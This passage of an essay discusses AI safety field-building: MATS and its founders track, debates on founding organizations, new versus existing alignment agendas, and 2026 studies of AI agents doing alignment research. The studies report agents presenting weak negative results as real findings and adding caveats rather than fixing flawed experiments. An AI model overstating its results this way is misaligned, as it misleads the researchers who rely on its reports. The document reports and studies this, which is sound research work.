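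It is harder to say how many of the organizations would exist without MATS. Hobbhahn thinks Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened". He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let people get acquainted and watch each other's research without committing to anything. This explanation is specific and believable, and it credits the other people in the program more than the mentor. But Apollo said at its launch that many of its team had worked together before, and MATS tends to feature alumni who think highly of it.

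Timaeus and Simplex might have been more likely to be founded anyway, perhaps later and by different people, because their central theories already existed and interested other people. Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, says he would otherwise have been learning an abstract theory of reasoning because he liked the mathematics. MATS probably changed what he worked on, though he went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before founding the center.

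Following the applicants on MATS's waiting list would give a better answer, but it would take several cohorts because the numbers in each are small. If 10 percent of the 126 people with offers in summer 2026 and 5 percent of the roughly 63 on the waiting list went on to found an organization, that would be about 13 people and three people, a difference that could easily be chance. MATS could learn something sooner by asking co-founders separately when they met, when they had the idea, and what they would have done if MATS had rejected them.

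### The 2025 debate about founders

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd argued that the field loses potential founders because it gives more status to researchers and prolific writers than to people who build organizations. He acknowledged that he had founded an organization himself and that many of his claims needed more support. The post started the online debate in which critics questioned the quality of MATS fellows and the choice of MATS mentors.

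Kidd's main argument was that AI safety needed new organizations because existing ones couldn't absorb as many people as he wanted the field to add. Applications to MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year from prospective mentors and 1.8-fold from fellows, while the number of people working in AI safety research grew only 1.25-fold. Kidd wanted the field to be 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At 1.25-fold a year, it would be about six times larger. Tenfold growth would require a rate of about 1.33, and hundredfold growth about 1.78, close to the rate at which fellows' applications were growing.

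He also argued that the people most worried about AI tend to be cautious and theoretical, while founders need to be willing to take risks. He wanted funders to ask explicitly for new organizations, and career advisers to treat founding as a standard path. As an example of useful support, he cited a workshop that Lightcone Infrastructure ran in the winter of 2021–22. Without it, he thought he would have struggled to make the connections that let MATS grow.

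A commenter called Neel, evidently the MATS mentor Neel Nanda, thought people should generally get experience in the field before founding anything, because a founder constantly has to judge what is best, has no mentor to defer to, and often gets no clear feedback after a mistake. He thought this applied even to organizations working within an existing agenda, and that most attempts to found one in interpretability, his own area, looked doomed. He didn't mind inexperienced founders joining experienced ones, but struggled to think of a successful organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

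Someone asked whether Apollo had had anyone experienced. One person named its chief operating officer, who had spent more than 15 years growing start-ups, but another pointed out that Nanda meant experience in AI safety. In its funding request, Apollo said that all six of its technical staff had done relevant alignment research. Apollo therefore fits Nanda's advice if a year or two of good research counts as experience, and it may have to count because the field is so young.

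Kidd replied that the best way to learn to found an organization is to do it, as with research. He reminded Nanda that Nanda had little mentoring experience and relatively few papers when MATS first approached him, and had since become one of the field's most influential mentors. But a weak mentor wastes three months of a few fellows' time, while a weak organization can waste much more. Apollo estimated in 2023 that each additional researcher or engineer would cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year. At the middle of that range, a team of eight that accomplishes nothing in two years would waste $3.2 million.

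When a commenter pressed him, Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organizations, and said he had mainly meant that people can learn on the job in field-building, advocacy and product development. Another commenter doubted even that, because someone who advocates for a policy needs to understand the arguments for it.

The critic who thought MATS fellows were getting worse wanted more organizations too, but only from founders who had good strategic judgment and had either shown it in public writing or spent substantial time with a mentor who had. Otherwise, he expected young founders to end up selling AI companies training tasks only vaguely connected to safety. Kidd knew of two start-ups from the AI safety community that did this, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted safety. The critic answered that the business had only recently become profitable and offered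 to bet that many more such start-ups would appear.

### A fifth evaluations company

One participant argued that people should found organizations to work on problems everyone else is neglecting, and so shouldn't start "the 5th evals company or the 4th interp lab". Someone who wants to do standard evaluations can join METR, an established nonprofit, but new kinds of evaluation might still justify a new organization.

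This participant was also skeptical of Kidd's practical advice, which included joining an incubator, circulating a one-page pitch and talking to investors. All of these mean asking other people what is worth doing. If nobody else has noticed a problem, asking around won't reveal it. This concern resembles the one about mentors who rate unfamiliar ideas, since a founder who changes a pitch until funders like it may end up with a plan the funders already had in mind.

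Kidd thought such feedback could reveal gaps, because many funders and founders have lists of things they want someone to build. He also saw nothing wrong with another evaluations company. He counted only three or four decent-sized organizations doing this work, while the models they test are large and keep changing. A new one could specialize in biological risk, cyberattacks or the manipulation of people, for example.

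Apollo faced a version of this objection in 2023, when METR was still called ARC Evals. It answered that it would focus narrowly on deception, while ARC Evals tested for many dangerous abilities. It added that a second team would be worthwhile even if both had the same focus, as long as they didn't make all the same mistakes.

That argument supports adding a second team much better than it supports adding a fifth. Suppose each team independently misses a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. Two teams would both miss it 4 percent of the time, so the second prevents a lot of mistakes. Four teams would all miss it 0.16 percent of the time and five 0.03 percent, so the fifth adds almost nothing. Teams that use similar methods will also share many blind spots, so an extra team adds even less. These diminishing returns don't apply to a specialist that tests for a danger nobody else covers, and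 both sides seemed to agree on that.

Events have since strengthened Kidd's case for more capacity. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that outside evaluators need the same access as employees to do meaningful testing, because tests of a finished model can miss problems that arise earlier. If each large AI company needs a team like the six people going to OpenAI, the existing organizations won't have enough staff. They could hire more people, though, and the work would mostly suit extenders.

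### MATS's Founding and Field-Building track

MATS acted on Kidd's position in autumn 2026 by opening a track for prospective founders, field-builders and experienced generalists. The first cohort began on September 28 and runs for ten weeks, so it has no results yet. Its fellows can apply for the same extension as researchers.

MATS says there are "more promising ideas than there are 'general managers' to champion them", and that funding is growing faster than organizations' capacity to use it. The track is therefore mainly a response to a shortage of people who can run projects and organizations. It doesn't exclude new research agendas, but MATS didn't set it up to produce them.

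The streams vary widely in how much they let fellows decide. In one, fellows spend the first week or two working out what to do and the rest of the program doing it. They can use the office of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and the mentor promises a lot of freedom, at least two half-hour meetings a week, and introductions to useful people. At Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit concerned with the interests of AI systems themselves, fellows can pitch ideas, but the project has to fit Eleos's priorities.

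Halcyon, which backs new organizations, has two kinds of role in one stream. Fellows who want to build a product or organization get "full freedom" and need only rough ideas when they arrive, which is closer to an agenda-originating program than almost anything in MATS's research streams. Generalists have a fairly ordinary assignment. Their priority is to go through a database of thousands of people and match them with Halcyon's companies.

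Halcyon's entry requirements are also partly consistent with Nanda's view. Halcyon asks builders for strong technical skills, domain expertise and experience with a usable product, and generalists for at least five years of relevant work. The BlueDot mentor is open to people from a wide range of backgrounds, which fits Kidd's view that people can learn some kinds of founding on the job.

The track will continue in winter 2027, when MATS plans to lengthen it to 12 weeks. A new stream will help fellows build companies that provide tools for checking and securing AI systems. Fellows can propose a project or develop one from a shortlist of open problems. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists Alex Holness-Tofts among the mentors. He works at Resolution, which has roots in another MATS stream through Timaeus, an organization that joined it.

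Founders may need more guidance than Halcyon's regular meetings provide. These last 45 minutes every other week, or less than four hours over the ten-week program. A research fellow gets at least ten hours with a mentor in the same period, usually on a question the mentor already understands. Halcyon also offers extra meetings and a shared chat channel, and a first-time founder with full freedom would be wise to use them.

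## Whether alignment needs new agendas or more work on existing ones

MATS opened its track for founders because it thought the field had more promising ideas than people to lead work on them. AFFINE's organizers, by contrast, believe that alignment lacks basic concepts and that researchers are developing new ones at a "troublingly slow" rate. If they are right, mentor-led fellowships send most newcomers to less important work.

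### The case for extending existing agendas

An idea does little to make AI safer until somebody has developed and tested it. When yams and colleagues held their 31 interviews in 2024, safety teams at the largest AI companies had a long backlog of experiments to run, as well as questions nobody had yet turned into experiments. The teams mostly wanted experienced Iterators to work through the backlog.

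| Type of organization | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research, according to its funders | Iterators | Connectors |

Most small organizations had formed around one Connector's vision and needed people to pursue it. Academics valued Connectors more than the companies did, but they also wanted Iterators most. Funders of independent research thought there were plenty of talented applicants, and would rather have seen more proposals in a few promising directions than many speculative new agendas. One interviewee, asked whether their organization could use another "big ideas" person, said that the ideas "would have to be really good", because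 many such people don't have very good ones.

One reader objected that adding people to the same direction brings diminishing returns, because if, say, 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably done much of the easy work. Someone who had worked on the report replied that many interviewees wanted something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. The respondent thought each agenda could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and money, and compared the field to physics just after relativity, when second-rate physicists could do first-rate work, a remark they attributed to Paul Dirac.

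At that ratio, only 2 or 3 percent of new hires would be Connectors. MATS may already produce a larger share than these employers wanted, possibly about 8 percent, based on Ryan Kidd's guess.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the field's central ideas are still its best bets, and that more people should pursue them because this will "yield demonstrable results". This argument doesn't depend on what employers want. The debate agenda supports it to some extent, because people extending the agenda did most of the testing.

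### What employers' demand can't measure

Another reader of the 2024 report pointed out that asking organizations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The company needs only one, even though the economy may need more companies. Similarly, someone with a new research agenda usually has to find a grant or start an organization, so one can't tell from employers' vacancies whether the field needs that person. The reply was that MATS had deliberately avoided saying much about the talent needed to found new organizations.

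Yams and colleagues were mainly describing the job and funding market, which they thought offered few opportunities for theory unconnected to current approaches to AI. Their description is useful to people looking for work, but a funder can't use it to judge whether that theory deserves more support.

In the 23 interviews MATS held in late 2025, organizations still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical ones expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. They thought AI would do more of the day-to-day running of experiments. Organizations also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Their main constraint at the time was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others.

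Someone who worked on the study explained in the comments that AI companies still want Iterators, but look for ones who are also something like Connectors or who at least have "extreme research taste". An Iterator with extreme taste could still spend a whole career on existing agendas, so this is weaker support for new agendas than it first appears.

The change is also mostly in what employers predict rather than whom they hire. MATS described the study as a synthesis of impressions and gave no counts, so "most" could mean only a handful of organizations. In 2024, interviewees did not consistently agree in their predictions about future needs. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS had not formally checked.

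### The case for new agendas

To extend an agenda usefully, researchers need to know roughly what problem it is meant to solve. AFFINE's organizers argue that alignment researchers don't yet know this, because nobody has good enough concepts of mind, values or purpose to state the central problems properly. They call the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning its researchers don't share a framework for judging what counts as a good question or answer.

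Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI system shares its developers' values. They measure how often it refuses harmful requests, and after a hundred experiments they raise the rate from 80 to 99 percent. But the system could be refusing because it cares about the harm, or because it has learned a habit that holds in situations like the ones they tested. If nobody can say what would distinguish a value from a habit in a neural network, more experiments like these won't help much. Someone who worked out the distinction could make the earlier experiments more informative.

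AFFINE's organizers think researchers avoid such questions because funders and peers reward work that is easy to understand, and most training programs want results within months. Researchers therefore borrow methods from other sciences and solve related problems instead, such as controlling AI systems that are not yet very capable. If this is right, the same incentives partly explain why there are so many jobs for Iterators, so the number of jobs is poor evidence that the field needs Iterators most.

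But better concepts can also come from experiments. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd observed that language models seem to understand human values, contrary to what people had expected. Researchers learned this by building and testing systems. He also warned that the field could be in "the calm before the storm", because a system that understands people's values may still pursue other goals. It is unclear whether experiments can settle how systems that are much more capable will behave.

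### What researchers told AE Studio

AE Studio, the company where Marc Carauleanu works on self-other overlap, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in spring 2024. According to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, respondents generally didn't think that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well, or that current research was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

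Only the answer about coverage directly supports creating new agendas. Research could be off track because its agendas are wrong, or because the right agendas have too few people working on them. Respondents were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, which already have many agendas, and least excited about theory. Many apparently wanted more approaches but weren't enthusiastic about the most theoretical ones.

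AE Studio suspects that researchers favor evaluations and interpretability because progress there can be quick, measurable and prestigious. This is plausible, but researchers might also favor them because they work better. It would be clearer to ask respondents how they would divide the next 100 researchers between existing agendas and new ones.

Kidd thought the sample was "probably not representative" of the field, then added that it might be. AE Studio had recruited nearly all the respondents through online forum posts. One reader, who quit the survey because it was too long, guessed that the people who finished it were mostly junior and had more time. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of respondents had funding for their work and about 75 percent had been doing it for more than a year. Eighteen percent said they led or helped lead an alignment organization.

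These figures make it hard to dismiss the respondents as beginners, but the donation figures in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) partly fit that view. AE Studio gave $40 to an AI safety organization for each eligible respondent, for a total of $3,720, which implies 93 eligible respondents. About two thirds of the money went to AI Safety Camp and MATS. This suggests that many respondents felt close to programs for newcomers, though experienced researchers support those programs too.

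Berg and colleagues were open about AE Studio's enthusiasm for neglected approaches, which the results appeared to support. The ranking of research areas is the best-supported result, because MATS commented that its summer 2024 applicants and prospective mentors had similar priorities. MATS gave no comparable evidence about coverage.

### Betting on several agendas

Kidd favors the central ideas and also wants more new ones. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the field has tended to focus too much on whichever agendas looked best and should pursue a portfolio instead. The leading approaches may fail, and many of them depend on someone else's approach succeeding.

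An example with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose 100 researchers on the leading agenda have a 30 percent chance of solving an important part of alignment. With 90 researchers the chance would be 28 percent, because the last ten mostly run less important experiments. The other ten could work in pairs on five new agendas, each with a 2 percent chance of solving the same part. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of the six agendas succeeds is 35 percent. Moving ten people would raise the chance of success by five points, even though each new agenda would almost certainly fail.

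If each new agenda had only a 0.2 percent chance, the total would fall to 29 percent and the ten people should have stayed where they were. The break-even chance is about 0.6 percent, or about 1.4 percent if the last ten people on the leading agenda add five points instead of two. People who accept the portfolio argument can still disagree about how many researchers should look for new agendas. Someone who thinks that existing agendas could each absorb another 100 Iterators, and that most new ideas are bad, will want very few researchers to do so.

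The calculation also assumes that the agendas fail for unrelated reasons. Five new ways of reading a model's internal activity might all fail if that activity is misleading. A new agenda is worth more if it could still succeed when the central ones fail, so funders should consider how much the agendas differ as well as how many there are.

Funders may have become more willing to support speculative research. In its 2024 comment to AE Studio, MATS wrote that it wanted to encourage new paradigms but that funders seemed to set a high bar for such work. By January 2026, Kidd thought Coefficient Giving had recently done an "amazing job" of supporting novel research. This is one person's assessment, and Coefficient Giving funds the organization he leads.

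### What AI agents did with well-specified work

AI tools could change this balance by making some kinds of research take much less effort. AFFINE's organizers expect AI to improve fastest at "in-frame" research, where the problem is well defined and the answer is easy to check. People would then be needed mainly to find the right problems. Two studies from summer 2026 bear on this prediction. Their results differ, but are easier to interpret because both mainly used Claude Opus 4.8.

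In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known alignment problems to fix, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Chen was in Anthropic's fellows program. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a way to train a small model, trained it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. All five could see one another's results.

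The score combined three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, so agents had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed 40 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third scored zero, while one that closed 20 percent on all three scored 20 percent. The researchers also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

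The agents made progress on all ten problems, and their top methods also improved results on a benchmark they hadn't known about. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

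Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for each human, which made many more attempts affordable.

The researchers also gave 30 agent runs a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so having a senior person suggest a method seems to have added little for this kind of task. But people had chosen the ten problems and the benchmarks, so the agents never had to decide what was worth improving.

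Without a novelty requirement, the agents mostly followed the literature, and 98 percent of their methods on sycophancy used the same basic technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged novel, the winning method did much better in behavioral audits for power seeking but worse in those for sycophancy. This resembles the portfolio argument on a small scale, since novelty sometimes helped but didn't guarantee a better result.

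Chen and colleagues don't claim that their results carry over to problems without good measurements. They point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or because they seemed too minor in weaker models. Somebody has to notice such a failure and work out how to measure it before agents can start working on it.

### What AI agents did with open questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the main research question from each of two unpublished AI papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of access to AI models, additional computing power and the web. The papers' original researchers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

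The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with hypotheses close to those of the original researchers, rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as real findings.

The agents also handled setbacks badly. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that the humans later found, but the agents added caveats rather than redesigning their experiments. Both finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

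Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI agent had done the work, and may have preferred the methods they had used themselves. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the problem was the model or the software around it, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to try more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5, so this result may not hold for long.

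Together, the two studies support AFFINE's prediction that well-specified work will be automated first. Agents could improve a score they received every hour or so, but couldn't tell whether they had answered an open question. The studies don't show that AI will replace extenders and leave only people who originate agendas, because Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed even on questions that other people had already chosen. Much of an extender's work involves similar judgments about which evidence would settle a question and when an approach has failed, and those judgments remain valuable for both old and new agendas.

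### Which people the field would need

In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Amplifiers would probably become the most sought-after of the three types within a year or two. He reasoned that AI tools reduce the technical skill people need to contribute, so management and people skills become the main constraint. He acknowledged that this prediction depended on his forecast of AI progress.

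There was already some demand for managers. In a comment on the 2024 report, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that managers were the most important role the team was hiring for. A contributor to the report estimated that adding one manager makes it possible to add another five to ten Iterators.

But if AI agents replace many of those Iterators, there will be fewer people to manage. Kidd's forecast then holds only if people who are good at managing researchers are also good at directing AI agents. Coordination seems to help agents. When Chen and colleagues stopped them from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent, though this was a single run. But setting up a forum where agents share results is closer to engineering than to helping a discouraged colleague.

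The technical organizations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable. This is compatible with Kidd's forecast, since an organization might need one better idea and five more people to coordinate the work on it. Both forecasts imply less demand for beginners who mainly run experiments. MATS also heard that senior engineers get more from AI tools because they notice badly designed code, which junior engineers often accept uncritically.

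Fellows learn research taste partly by running experiments and seeing how results can mislead them. If an AI agent runs the experiments, fellows have more time to think about research questions but may get less practice at recognizing misleading results, whether their program favors new agendas or existing ones.

### Whether a new agenda has time to mature

Short timelines are a serious objection to starting new agendas. In the January interview, Kidd took 2033 as his median date for AGI, based on the forecasting site Metaculus, with about a 20 percent chance by 2028. If someone starts in early 2027 and takes two years to develop an agenda, and other people then need five years to test it, the results will arrive in 2034, when by that forecast AGI more likely than not already exists. Seven years isn't especially slow, since work on debate has already taken longer.

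Kidd also thinks AGI could be more dangerous the sooner it arrives, because people would have less time to prepare. He would therefore give extra weight to the earlier dates, when an improvement to an existing method is more likely to be ready than a new theory. Even the reader who warned in 2024 of diminishing returns thought adding people to crowded directions might be worthwhile if time was short.

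The objection is weaker if AI systems can do much of the later work. Kidd said that much of the field's funding and staff supports building AI systems that speed up alignment research more than AI development in general. Such systems might do decades of human work in a short period. He therefore wants people to pursue even very long-term plans now, because the better people understand a plan, the easier it will be to hand over to them.

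On this view, a new agenda has to be clear enough for AI systems to continue it, even if it doesn't mature before AGI. In the example above, the first two years would matter more than the next five, and the person could finish those two years by early 2029. The two agent studies suggest that "clear enough" currently means having a good way to measure success. Agents made rapid progress when people had supplied one, and little progress when the agents had only a question.

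Some people reject the whole strategy because they think an AI system capable of solving alignment would already be dangerous. AFFINE's organizers point out that even if the system were trustworthy, people would find it very hard to evaluate intellectual work they couldn't do themselves. Chen and colleagues could test whether a model had become less sycophantic. But if an AI system produced a new theory of what values are, there might be no such test, and somebody would have to judge the argument. The best judges would probably be people who had spent years trying to develop such a theory, even if they had failed.
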